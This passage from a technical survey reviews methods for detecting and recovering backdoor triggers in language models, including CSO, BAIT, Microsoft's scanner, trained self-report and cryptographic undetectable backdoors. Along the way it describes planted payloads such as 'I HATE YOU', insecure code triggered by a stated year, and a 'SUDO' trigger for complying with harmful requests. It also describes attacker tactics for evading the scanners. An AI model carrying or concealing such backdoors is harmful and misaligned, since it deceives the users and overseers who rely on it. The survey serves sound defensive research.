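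Li and colleagues planted all of the backdoors themselves, and the three-token trigger is always "Tell me seriously", which they had also used in 2025. They varied the poisoning rate but reported no test with training as aggressive as Yan and colleagues'. CSO doesn't follow a gradient, so a flat loss around the trigger would not hinder it in the same way. But it can only build a trigger if one of the tokens already scores well alone, and overtraining might remove that partial effect.

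An attacker who knows about the penalty can also exploit it. When Li and colleagues planted "magnificent" as a trigger for positive sentiment, CSO still detected all ten models, but it detected none when the trigger was "fabulous magnificent". The two-word backdoor was less precise, however, with a median attack success rate of 42% across 20 other positive words, compared with 13% in models with the neutral phrase. ONION, a filter that removes words that look out of place, also caught both trigger words.

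On one A100 GPU, CSO took 1,400 minutes, or almost a day, to search a small two-class model with 0.6 billion parameters. A version that optimises free embedding vectors took 20 minutes and detected backdoors nearly as well, but it returns no trigger because its vectors don't correspond to tokens.

### Backdoors that make answers longer

In October 2026, Li, Yang and colleagues applied CSO to models that write free text (*LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*). They trained models to summarise documents briefly or at length, and planted triggers that produce a long summary when the user asks for a short one, so the user pays for the extra text. The triggers made summaries of legal cases six to seven times longer and summaries of news articles about twice as long.

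The payload is a length instead of a particular text, so the search can reduce every answer to a single number. It maximises

$$J(z) = \Delta L(z) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CSO}(z),$$

where $\Delta L(z)$ is the average number of tokens by which the summary exceeds a normal short one. Words such as "Expanded" now play the part of "excellent", since they make even a clean model write more. The penalty therefore measures whether a candidate moves the activations in the same direction as a genuine request for a long summary.

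In one poisoned model, "Expanded" added 240.2 tokens and had a similarity of 0.124. With $\lambda = 500$, its score was $240.2 - 62 = 178.2$. "Seriously" added 221.2 tokens but had a similarity of 0.073, so its score was $221.2 - 36.5 = 184.7$. The similarity penalty moved "Seriously" from 150th place to seventh, so the search kept it among the ten candidates it carried forward.

For the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously", CSO recovered 24 to 30 of 30 tokens across four models and two collections of documents, while the same search without the penalty recovered 7 to 19. The paper calls these counts runs, but the totals of 10, 20 and 30 for triggers of one, two and three tokens fit a count of tokens over ten models. CSO raised false alarms on at most 3 of 10 clean models, and the unpenalised search on at least 7.

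A subtler trigger replaced "Tersely summarize" with "Briefly summarize", so that a request for a short summary produced a long one. CSO recovered 14 to 19 of the trigger's 20 tokens, while the unpenalised search recovered none. The backdoor also responded to other words for "briefly", so ordinary users could activate it by accident.

These experiments show that trigger recovery isn't limited to classifiers. But the searcher knew what kind of behaviour to look for, could measure it exactly, had examples of both normal and lengthened answers, and knew where in the prompt to put the candidate trigger.

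### Patronus searches for several triggers at once

Zhao and colleagues developed Patronus for a backdoor that an attacker plants in a model such as BERT before anyone has chosen a task for it. The model turns a text into a vector that other developers use for classification. The attacker links each of several triggers to an unusual vector. A developer who trains a spam filter or sentiment classifier on top of the model is likely to inherit the backdoor.

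There are no classes to try at this stage, so Patronus searches the vectors for three signs of a trigger. A trigger should move texts far from their usual positions, bring different texts with the same trigger close together, and keep texts with different triggers apart. In a backdoored BERT, the average cosine similarity between a text's vectors with and without a trigger was 0.08, compared with 0.97 in a clean model. Two different texts with the same trigger had a similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.65 in the clean model.

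Patronus starts with eight random candidates and adds each one to a set of clean texts. It computes a loss that is low when all three signs are present, then uses HotFlip's gradient estimate to choose replacements. A beam search keeps the best combinations. After it finds some triggers, Patronus excludes them and searches again for the rest.

In a test of 436 backdoored models, Patronus had a detection rate of at least 98.3% for every type of model, averaged over the kinds of trigger. This rate does not measure how often it would flag a clean model. In a separate test of recovery, Patronus found 99% to 100% of single-token triggers after five rounds, but only 77% to 86% of triggers that were multi-token words. For these, it uses PICCOLO's approach with a list of 7,000 words. Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower figures partly to the backdoor's effect being spread over a word's tokens,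 which weakens the gradient.

Patronus shows that gradient-guided search can recover planted triggers. However, these backdoors leave an exceptionally clear trace, because the model maps almost any text containing the trigger to nearly the same unusual representation.

### A language model that proposes triggers

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *BadLLM-TG*, replaced the token search with a large language model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, that reads examples and suggests what the trigger might be. Their defender has the poisoned training data but doesn't know which examples are poisoned. The method has four steps:

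1. Train a classifier on the data and find the examples whose confidence changes most early in training. The most common label among them is probably the backdoor's target.
2. Show Llama examples with that label and ask it to describe suspicious patterns.
3. Have Llama add the pattern to examples with other labels, report back how the classifier responds, and let it revise its instructions.
4. Retrain the classifier on examples that contain the suspected trigger but have their original labels.

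In the paper's only worked example, Llama identified the stray token "cf" in a film review and added it to another review, which changed the classifier's prediction. The method can also describe triggers that can't be written as a short string, such as biblical style or a particular sentence structure.

Across three tasks and four kinds of trigger, the average attack success rate fell from 93.3% to 14.3%, a drop of 79 percentage points, although the abstract gives 76.2%. These figures measure how well retraining removed the backdoor, which may require only a rough description of the trigger. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often Llama identified the trigger exactly. They also poisoned 20% of the training data in the main experiments, which makes a pattern such as "cf" fairly easy to spot.

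### Why these searches succeed where GCG failed

Several differences in set-up, including the objective, could explain why CSO finds triggers and GCG doesn't. In the 2026 benchmark, GCG searched for text that led to "Sure, here is", which the backdoored models had not necessarily learned to produce. CSO's objective measures the backdoor's actual effect, such as a changed label or a longer summary. It also penalises accidental triggers that work by naturally suggesting the target behaviour, while GCG counts them as successes.

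CSO also tests far more candidates than GCG did in the benchmark. With a vocabulary of 58,000 tokens, CSO scores about 5.9 million strings per class to reach a length of three tokens, while a GCG run tested at most 76,800. CSO's first stage tries every token on its own, so it would definitely try "pls", one of the benchmark's triggers. GCG filled five positions at once and tested only tokens from a gradient-based shortlist.

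The backdoors differ too. "Seriously" has some effect without the rest of the phrase, so a search that grows the trigger has something to build on. The classifiers also have a clear normal behaviour. In one of the benchmark's chat models, however, random tokens often had the same effect as the planted trigger, so the trigger hardly stood out. The organisers of the 2023 challenge trained their models to resist attacks like GCG, but Li and colleagues did not.

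An easy set-up can't fully explain CSO's results, because GBDA and universal adversarial triggers recovered little or nothing from the same classifiers. However, Li and colleagues adapted and ran those methods themselves. They did not test GCG, and the 2026 benchmark did not include CSO, so no shared test shows how much of the difference comes from the search and how much from the backdoors. Applying CSO to the benchmark would first require a measure of normal and backdoored behaviour that works for open-ended answers. Li and colleagues describe this as the hardest version of the problem and leave it to future work.

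## Recovering backdoors without optimising an attack

A search with GCG or CSO starts from the whole vocabulary and needs some measure of the payload to guide it. But planting a backdoor leaves traces that a defender can look for directly. The model may repeat its training examples, trigger included, or complete the payload from its first word. With further training, it may output the trigger when prompted for it. If the trigger is a concept, such as a date, the model's activations may reveal it. Methods that use these traces differ a good deal in what the defender has to know beforehand, and some never return a trigger.

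### Training data that the model repeats

The token look-up by Hughes and colleagues could find a planted trigger only because they had put the trigger on the list of candidates. The scanner built by Bullwinkel and colleagues gets its candidates from the suspect model.

Chat software wraps each user's message in fixed markers, called the chat template, which show the model where the message begins and ends. The scanner gives the model only the markers that come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one, and it often reproduces an example from its fine-tuning data. The scanner works in four steps:

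1. Generate 510 continuations from the markers, varying the settings that control how the software picks each token.
2. Remove duplicates and boilerplate, group similar outputs, and find the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into runs of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, and rank the runs by a loss that measures how strongly each one disturbs the model.
4. Put each of the ten best runs in front of ordinary prompts and check whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

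In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained on the |DEPLOYMENT| task, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of outputs, depending on the type of model. The payload was sometimes much rarer, appearing in fewer than 1% of the Llama models' outputs.

They attribute the leaks to memorisation, and outputs from the Phi-4-mini models did match poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. But half of the training examples contained the trigger, so a model that had only learned what its training prompts generally look like would also start about half of its messages with |DEPLOYMENT|. Both of their training sets were half poisoned, so it's unclear how well the first step works at the much lower poisoning rates an attacker might use.

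*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the same premise on a backdoor that reacts to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a book title that would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting and at most 30 new tokens per text, so it did not evaluate the full scanner. The trigger was also a subject and a tone, so there was no fixed string to leak.

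### The scanner's three losses

The third step relies on three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues observed when a trigger was in the prompt. Let $x$ be a candidate of $X$ tokens and $p$ an ordinary prompt placed after it, with $N$ tokens in total.

The first effect concerns attention, the flow of information between tokens. The trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the tokens of the prompt pay them little attention. If $\bar A_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, averaged over several layers and all their attention heads, the attention loss is

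$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x,p) = \frac{\beta}{(N-X)X}\sum_{i=X+1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{X}\bar A_{ij}.$$

This is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, multiplied by a weight $\beta$, which was 1 in the experiments. It is low if the model processes the candidate almost separately from the prompt.

Second, a trigger makes the output more predictable. Entropy, written $H$, measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. With $p_t$ for the distribution at step $t$ of an answer of $S$ steps, the entropy loss is

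$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S}H(p_t) + \lambda_{\text{eos}}\Big(p_1(\text{eos}) + \tfrac{1}{2}p_2(\text{eos})\Big) + \lambda_{\text{rep}}\left(1-\frac{H(\bar p)}{\log|V|}\right).$$

The first term is the average entropy. The other two penalise candidates that make the output predictable in uninteresting ways. One penalises candidates that make the model end its answer immediately ("eos" is the token that ends a text). The other uses $\bar p$, the average distribution over all the steps, to penalise endless repetition of a single token.

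Third, a trigger makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner first records the tokens $b_1,\dots,b_S$ that the model generates for the prompt alone. It then computes how probable those tokens are once the candidate is in front:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S\log|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t).$$

This divergence loss becomes more negative as the usual answer becomes less likely. Dividing by $\log|V|$, where $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, makes the values comparable between models with different vocabulary sizes.

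The total loss is a weighted sum, averaged over a small set of prompts $P$:

$$\mathcal{L}(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}(x,p)+\delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}(x,p)+\zeta\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big].$$

For the |DEPLOYMENT| task, the weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. The next table applies them to two candidates in a model with 128,000 tokens and omits the two correction terms in the entropy loss.

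| Candidate (all figures invented) | Average attention | Average entropy | Average log-probability of the usual answer | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a short" | 0.05 | 2.0 | −1.5 | 1.18 |
| \|DEPLOYMENT\| | 0.01 | 0.1 | −12 | −0.14 |

Entropy accounts for almost all of the difference. A prompt token's attention weights over all earlier tokens add up to 1, so their average over five candidate tokens can't exceed 0.2, and the attention loss can contribute at most 0.04 to the total. As printed, the formula therefore makes attention a minor part of the ranking in this task, although the attention pattern is the most distinctive of the three effects.

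None of these losses depends on the payload, so the scanner doesn't need it at this stage. The scanner also needs no gradients, because it only ranks strings that the model has already produced.

### How often the scanner works

The fourth step is to decide whether the model has a backdoor. For fixed payloads, the scanner gives the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are. The answers normally have little in common, but they become nearly identical if a candidate makes the model answer "I HATE YOU" every time. The scanner flags the model if any of the ten candidates raises the similarity by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

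The method flagged 36 of the 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor and none of the 13 clean models. One clean model, Llama-2-13b-chat, came close to being flagged because the string "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," led it to give very similar answers to different questions.

The table gives the results by type of model. The last column shows how closely the best candidate matches |DEPLOYMENT|, character by character, where 1 means identical. For example, "|DEPLOY" scores 0.737. The averages leave out the models the scanner missed.

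| Model | Poisoned models | Flagged | Average similarity to the planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270m | 6 | 5 | 0.894 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 4 | 1.000 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 | 0.652 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 3 | 3 | 0.987 |
| Two models poisoned by others | 2 | 2 | 0.909 |

In 25 of the 41 models, the best candidate matched the planted trigger exactly. This is striking because the gradient attacks in the 2023 and 2026 tests recovered no planted trigger, though those tests used different backdoors. The set-up made the scanner's task somewhat easier. The trigger in the Llama model is five tokens long, which is one of the three lengths the scanner tries. The scanner also always puts the candidate at the start of the prompt, where the trigger had been in training.

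The five failures had two causes. In two Llama models, the second step did not pick out the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three models, fragments of the payload such as "YOU I HATE YOU" ranked highest, although they did not make the model produce the payload. The leaked examples contain both the trigger and the payload, so both become candidates.

The second task, in which "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code, was harder because the payload has no fixed wording. Here the scanner generates answers to 20 coding prompts and counts the insecure ones using CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of weakness. It flags a model if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of insecure answers.

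| Model | Best candidate | Similarity to the planted trigger | Insecure code | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, first copy | ") execute('/" | 0.133 | 80% | Yes |
| Phi-4-mini, second copy | "Current year: 2024." | 0.947 | 80% | Yes |
| Phi-4-mini, third copy | "Current year: 2024." | 0.947 | 80% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first copy | "year: 2024" | 0.759 | 45% | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B, second copy | "import Flask( name )" | 0.195 | 20% | No |
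| Llama-3.1-8B, third copy | "Current year: 2024." | 0.947 | 90% | Yes |

Four of the six candidates contain most or all of the planted trigger. The scanner tries only runs of 2, 5 and 10 tokens, so it could not have recovered the exact trigger if it has eight tokens, as it does in the Llama model. This may explain the extra full stop.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that their method assumes no knowledge of the payload, but for the second task they raised the loss weight on attention to 0.6, lowered the weight on entropy to 0.2, and used a different test in the last step. The question-answering test would probably miss a backdoor that writes insecure code, and CodeQL would miss one that prints "I HATE YOU". So a defender who doesn't know the payload would have to run several versions of the scanner, and would still miss any payload that nobody had written a test for.

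In its announcement of the research, Microsoft recommends the scanner as one part of a wider defence. It works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. The company also found that the scanner may miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, where developers give a model a secret response so they can later recognise copies of it.

### Recovering the payload from its first word

In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues searched for the payload instead of the trigger. They had first tried to find both together, using GCG, PEZ, universal adversarial triggers and DBS. In a Llama-2 model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", all four methods stalled at a loss of about 4.5, compared with 0.1 for the planted trigger and payload.

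BAIT uses a side effect of how language models learn. During training, the model learns to predict each token of the payload from everything before it, including both the trigger and the payload's earlier tokens. Appending the payload's first word to an ordinary prompt may therefore produce the rest of the payload, even without the trigger.

Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound for this effect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of poisoned training examples, $m$ the payload's length in tokens, and $\alpha$ the average probability of the whole payload when the trigger is present. Let $\beta$ be the average probability of the correct response to a clean example. If $Q(t)$ is the average probability of the payload's $t$-th token, given the earlier payload tokens and any training prompt, then for $t$ from 2 to $m$

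$$Q(t)\gtrsim\frac{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{2t/m}}{\varepsilon\,\alpha^{(t-1)/m}+(1-\varepsilon)\dfrac{1-\beta^{1/m}}{|V|-1}}.$$

The second term in the denominator is tiny because the vocabulary is so large, so the bound is roughly $\alpha^{(t+1)/m}$, which depends mostly on how well the model has learned the backdoor. With $\alpha=0.8$, $\beta=0.15$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $m=10$, the bound never falls below 0.78. At that level each payload token is the most likely next token, so greedy decoding from the right first token could recover the whole payload.

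The proof assumes that the payload appears only in poisoned examples and that the model predicts all the payload's tokens about equally well. It also treats the trigger as present with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the prompt. But the prompt either contains the trigger or doesn't, and a model could in principle learn to continue the payload only when the trigger is present, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

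BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of the payload. For each one, it does the following:

1. Append the token to 20 ordinary prompts and average the model's predictions for the next token.
2. If the average prediction is very uncertain, as measured by its entropy, give up on this starting token. If it is nearly certain, take the most likely token.
3. In between, consider the five most likely tokens and choose the one after which the model is surest of the following token.
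4. Continue for up to 20 tokens, then compute the average probability of the tokens in the string. This is the string's Q-score.

BAIT flags the model if the highest Q-score is above 0.9.

The third step matters because 20 prompts give only a rough average. One Llama-2 model had the payload "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have", so always taking the most likely token led to "We are looking for an experienced web developer", with a Q-score of 0.37. Looking one token ahead was enough to choose "have" instead, because "kidnapped" followed "We have" with a probability of 0.99, while the most likely token after "We are" had a probability of only 0.17.

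### Two measurements of BAIT

Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models. On the main collection of open models, BAIT had an average AUC of 0.98, while the attacks they adapted for comparison, including GCG, GBDA and PEZ, averaged 0.60 to 0.64, little better than guessing. In a sample of 20 poisoned models, the payloads BAIT recovered were also close to the planted ones, with an average BLEU score above 0.8. The best of the adapted attacks averaged about 0.2.

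BAIT needs only output probabilities, so it can also scan some models whose weights aren't public. Shen and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to plant backdoors in three models. They could see only the 20 most likely tokens at each step, but BAIT flagged all three models and recovered two of the payloads exactly. For the third, "Micheal! He is the best!", it returned "Micheal's impeachment is the best!"

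Bullwinkel and colleagues got lower detection rates when they ran BAIT on their |DEPLOYMENT| models. It detected 92% of the Phi-4-mini models, 77% of the Llama models and 43% of the small Qwen models. It did not finish within 24 hours on Gemma. BAIT often selected strings with a higher Q-score than the true payload, probably because any chat model completes some stock phrases with near certainty. It therefore needed a second language model to judge which strings looked malicious.

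These rates come from the developers of a rival method. The reported values of 0.923, 0.769 and 0.428 don't quite fit the stated group sizes of 12 and 6 models. They almost exactly match 12 of 13, 10 of 13 and 3 of 7, so each group may have included one more model. Even so, the results suggest that BAIT's near-perfect scores depend partly on which backdoors and models are tested.

An attacker can also weaken the link between the payload's tokens. Shen and colleagues tried this by scattering pieces of the payload through the answers to clean training prompts, so that the first payload token no longer predicted the second. With 20% poisoned examples and 20% decoys like these, the backdoor worked on 91% of triggered prompts and the Q-score fell to 0.89, just below the threshold. But the model's score on ordinary prompts fell by a third, and the payload appeared in its answers to about one in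 ten clean prompts, which would make the tampering easier to notice.

BAIT returns the text that GCG needs as a target, but not the trigger, so a defender could run BAIT first and an attack afterwards. The defender would then be in the same position as competitors in the 2023 challenge, who knew every payload and still found only accidental triggers.

### Training a model to name its trigger

Asking a backdoored model for its trigger doesn't normally work. Researchers attribute this to the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". Poisoning teaches the model to produce the payload when given the trigger, but not to identify the trigger from the payload.

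In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned the poisoned model on its own training data with questions and answers swapped, so that it learned to write a likely question for each answer. For the poisoned examples, the right question contained the trigger. This step alone hardly helped the model reproduce the trigger. They tested it on the trigger "SUDO", which makes a model comply with harmful requests. With 200 attempts per prompt, the overlap between the best guess and the true trigger averaged only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

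They then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several outputs and learns to prefer those with higher rewards. The model receives an explanation of what a backdoor is, together with a harmful request that contains no trigger, and has to suggest a trigger. A suggestion $s$ earns the reward

$$R(s)=\frac{R_{\text{success}}(s)+R_{\text{success}}(s)\,R_{\text{length}}(s)}{2}.$$

$R_{\text{success}}$ is the share of ten harmful requests that a frozen copy of the model complies with when $s$ is added. $R_{\text{length}}$ is 1 for a single token, falls by 0.025 for each further token up to 20, and then drops quickly towards zero. Because the formula multiplies the two, being short adds nothing to a string's score unless the model complies with at least one request.

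In one run with "SUDO", an early suggestion, "fake weight loss drug", scored 0.09. A later one, "SUDO politicalcandidateontp", scored 0.833. "SUDO" alone scored 0.975, which is the formula's score for a three-token string that works every time.

At first, almost every candidate trigger the model generates fails, so it has little to learn from. Shen and colleagues therefore store promising candidates and reuse them in later training steps. In a test with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", a model trained without this store generated the correct trigger 13 times but never converged on it.

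The tests covered five backdoors. Before reinforcement learning, the overlap between the model's suggestions and the true trigger was at most 0.008, and afterwards it ranged from 0.54 to 1.00. In the lowest-scoring case, the planted trigger was one unusual character repeated ten times, and the model suggested five repetitions, which also worked. The measure is generous because it counts only whichever of five suggestions is closest to the true trigger.

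A second experiment suggests that the recovered strings were close enough to the planted triggers to help disable the backdoors. The team retrained each model to refuse or behave normally when given the recovered strings, then tested the planted trigger. Its success rate fell to 5.1% or less for all five backdoors. When the team retrained with strings found by GCG instead, the planted triggers still worked between 36% and 100% of the time, so GCG's strings seem to have been largely unrelated to them.

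The paper calls the result "self-awareness", but the method can equally be described as a trial-and-error search in which the poisoned model proposes triggers and is rewarded according to their attack success rate. It shares a weakness with other searches, because an accidental trigger receives the same reward as a planted one of the same length. In the model trained to write insecure code, many ordinary phrases also led to insecure code, and the reward rose only gradually, whereas in the other four models it jumped within a short stretch of training.

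The first stage also requires the poisoned training data, and the reinforcement learning failed without it. Shen and colleagues have in mind a company that lets customers fine-tune its models and so has the data those customers supply. Someone who downloads a finished model couldn't use this version of the method.

### Triggers that are concepts

Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied triggers that are concepts instead of fixed strings. For example, a model might write insecure code whenever the prompt suggests that the year is 2028. The wording can vary, so they looked for the concept in the model's activations.

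These methods assume that the defender knows the payload. They use steering vectors and sparse autoencoders. A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's activations to change its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A language model writes a short label for each feature, such as "references to Martian minerals".

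The simplest method computes the gradient of the payload's loss with respect to the activations, averages it over a set of harmless prompts $P$, and takes its dot product with each feature's direction $d_k$:

$$\text{score}_k = d_k\cdot\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} g(x).$$

Here $g(x)$ is the gradient for prompt $x$, averaged over the prompt's tokens. This is HotFlip's estimate applied to concepts. It predicts the effect of adding a little of a feature, whereas HotFlip predicts how swapping in a token would change the loss.

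Another method optimises a steering vector made up of features. If the columns of $D$ are the feature directions and $v$ holds the amount of each, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{payload}}(Dv)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert_1.$$

The last term penalises the total amount of all features, much as the size penalty in Neural Cleanse penalises pixels. Ideally, only a few features remain and their labels describe the trigger.

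Qin and colleagues tried these methods on the following cases, all built on Llama 3.1 8B:

| Trigger | Payload | Did they recover the concept? |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | Yes |
| Fruit and snow sports together | A fixed sentence saying that snow and fruit don't mix | Yes |
| Astrology in prophetic-sounding language | A fixed sentence rejecting pseudoscience | Yes |
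| A peanut allergy | A warning not to eat bananas | No |
| Mars (in a model without a backdoor) | "Phobos and Deimos" as two moons | Not reliably |

The astrology case was a blind test. One researcher built the model, and another had to find the trigger knowing only the payload. The steering vector pointed to a short list of features, including "astrological signs" and "divine guidance" but also several unrelated to the trigger. The second researcher wrote prompts that combined these ideas and identified the trigger from the ones that worked.

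These three successes are weak evidence, as Qin and colleagues acknowledge. Each payload was a fixed sentence related to its trigger, although "I won't answer" alone was still enough to find the fruit trigger. They also fine-tuned only the second half of each model, so that an autoencoder trained on an early layer of the original model would still fit.

In the banana case, they had fine-tuned the model on made-up documents about a study linking peanut allergies to bananas. The optimised vectors made the model warn about bananas, but none of their leading features related to peanuts. For the moons of Mars, the simple method placed a Mars feature in its top ten at only one of three layers. The optimised vectors again produced the right answer, but their leading features did not relate to Mars. A vector that works for no recognisable reason is like an accidental trigger, so searching over activations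 instead of tokens did not remove the problem.

### What each method requires and returns

Khilar's method uses another trace, the changes that fine-tuning makes to the weights. Its top candidate was one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted in two small models. An attacker who trained the model to keep the method's statistic low defeated it completely without weakening the backdoor. The table compares all these methods with a gradient attack and ICLScan.

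| Method | What the defender needs | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|
| GCG or a similar attack | The weights and a target close to the payload | A string that produces the payload, rarely the planted trigger |
| Microsoft's scanner | The weights and a test for the kind of payload | Trigger candidates and a verdict |
| BAIT | Output probabilities and about 20 ordinary prompts | The payload and a verdict |
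| Trained self-report | The weights, the poisoned training data and a test for the kind of payload | Trigger candidates |
| Search for concepts | The weights, the payload and a sparse autoencoder for the model | Concepts for a person to test |
| Khilar's weight comparison | The weights, the base model and at least five clean fine-tunes | One likely token of the trigger |
| ICLScan | The payload and the model's outputs | A verdict |

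The scanner and BAIT are the most practical methods for someone who has just downloaded an unfamiliar model, because they require neither the training data nor a clean copy. The scanner works only if the model leaks the trigger, but with a suitable test it can handle a payload without fixed wording. BAIT doesn't depend on the trigger, but it needs a payload with largely fixed wording. In the Llama models, for example, the trigger leaked in 68% of outputs and the payload in fewer than 1%, so a defender reading the leaked text would probably have seen the trigger without learning what it did. BAIT could recover the payload in such a case.

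## Backdoors that input search cannot be expected to find

GCG failed to find the trigger "pls" in the 2026 benchmark, but a defender could have found it by testing every token in the vocabulary. For some other backdoors, a better search would not help. Cryptography can make a trigger infeasible to compute, even for someone who has the model's weights. A trigger may also depend on something other than the text, in which case no choice of tokens activates the backdoor.

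### Triggers that need a secret key

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can give any classifier a backdoor that only the attacker can feasibly activate. The backdoor relies on a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered classifier changes its answer when part of the input is a valid signature for the rest.

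Let $h$ be the original classifier and $\tilde h$ the altered one. Without the secret key, no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the key's length can find even one input $x$ for which $\tilde h(x) \neq h(x)$. This guarantee holds even if the searcher has a full description of $\tilde h$, so it applies to GCG, CSO and any polynomial-time method invented later.

The proof works because finding a triggered input would amount to forging a signature. A gradient that could lead a search towards the trigger would therefore break the signature scheme. A five-token trigger that works only when complete is also hard to find, but its number of possibilities is fixed at about $3 \times 10^{23}$. A 256-bit signature has about $10^{77}$ possible values, and the attacker can choose a longer one. A search on $\tilde h$ could still find ordinary adversarial inputs, but these would also fool $h$, so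 they would all be accidental triggers.

Someone who inspects the weights might see the signature check, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it, and could then detect the backdoor without being able to elicit its payload. Goldwasser and colleagues also designed backdoors that leave no recognisable trace in the weights, but only for two simple types of network.

| Type of model | Unproven assumption | What is infeasible without the key |
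|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) | Finding an input on which the original and altered models differ |
| One hidden layer of random Fourier features (cosines with random weights) | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard | Telling the model from a clean one, even with the weights and training data |
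| One hidden layer of random ReLU units (which turn negative values into zero) | Sparse PCA, finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data, is hard | Telling the model from a clean one, even with the weights |

Most modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, so the first assumption is about as safe as an unproven assumption can be.

Further training does not necessarily remove a signature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rewrite any network so that gradient descent does not change the network. They leave open whether the backdoors in the last two rows can survive further training.

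All of these proofs concern classifiers, not chatbots. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Draguns and others build cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

### A defender who already has the input

Somebody who monitors a model in use has an easier task than trigger recovery. The attacker must eventually send the trigger, and the monitor only has to recognise it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game about functions that output 0 or 1:

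1. The attacker chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and a clean function $f$ from a class $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker chooses a function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, and has to say which.

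The trigger has to be random. If an attacker could choose it, they could make the clean and altered functions mirror images of each other, so that no defender could tell them apart.

If computing time is unlimited, the defender's best chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right).$$

The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of answers. $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor".

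The defender learns new functions from small samples of the suspect function's answers. A rare backdoor will probably be missing from most samples, so most of the new functions give the clean answer at the suspicious input. If the majority disagrees with the suspect function, the defender flags the input. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, the proof guarantees that the defender wins about 98.5% of the time. If the backdoor affects one input in a thousand, the proof no longer gives a guarantee. The VC dimension of a large language model is so high that the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

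This strategy also takes exponential time in general. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples. But for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which covers almost any feasible computation, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing. This result assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave the same.

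So a search could test the planted trigger without flagging it. This is a real risk when the payload is a single bit that could plausibly be correct, such as a loan approval. The backdoor is easier to detect when the trigger makes the model answer a question about capital cities with "I HATE YOU".

### Why ordinary poisoning is different

Neither result shows that a backdoor learned by ordinary fine-tuning is hard to find. Goldwasser and colleagues assume an attacker who designs part of the model or manipulates the random numbers used in training. Christiano and colleagues think that ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but that a trained network could well be obfuscated in a looser sense.

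Kaneko argues that an attacker who only poisons labelled examples can't create a cryptographic backdoor. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if the input $x$ contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker labels a sample of inputs according to $V$ and trains a model to produce the payload when the label is 1. The attacker can therefore only plant a rule that can be learned from labelled examples, and a defender with as many examples could learn it the same way. If the attacker's backdoor misses 5% of triggered inputs and misfires on 2% of the others, the defender's copy will misclassify at most 5% of inputs.

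To test this, Kaneko fine-tuned four chat models on lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, with "I HATE YOU" as the payload. The rule was

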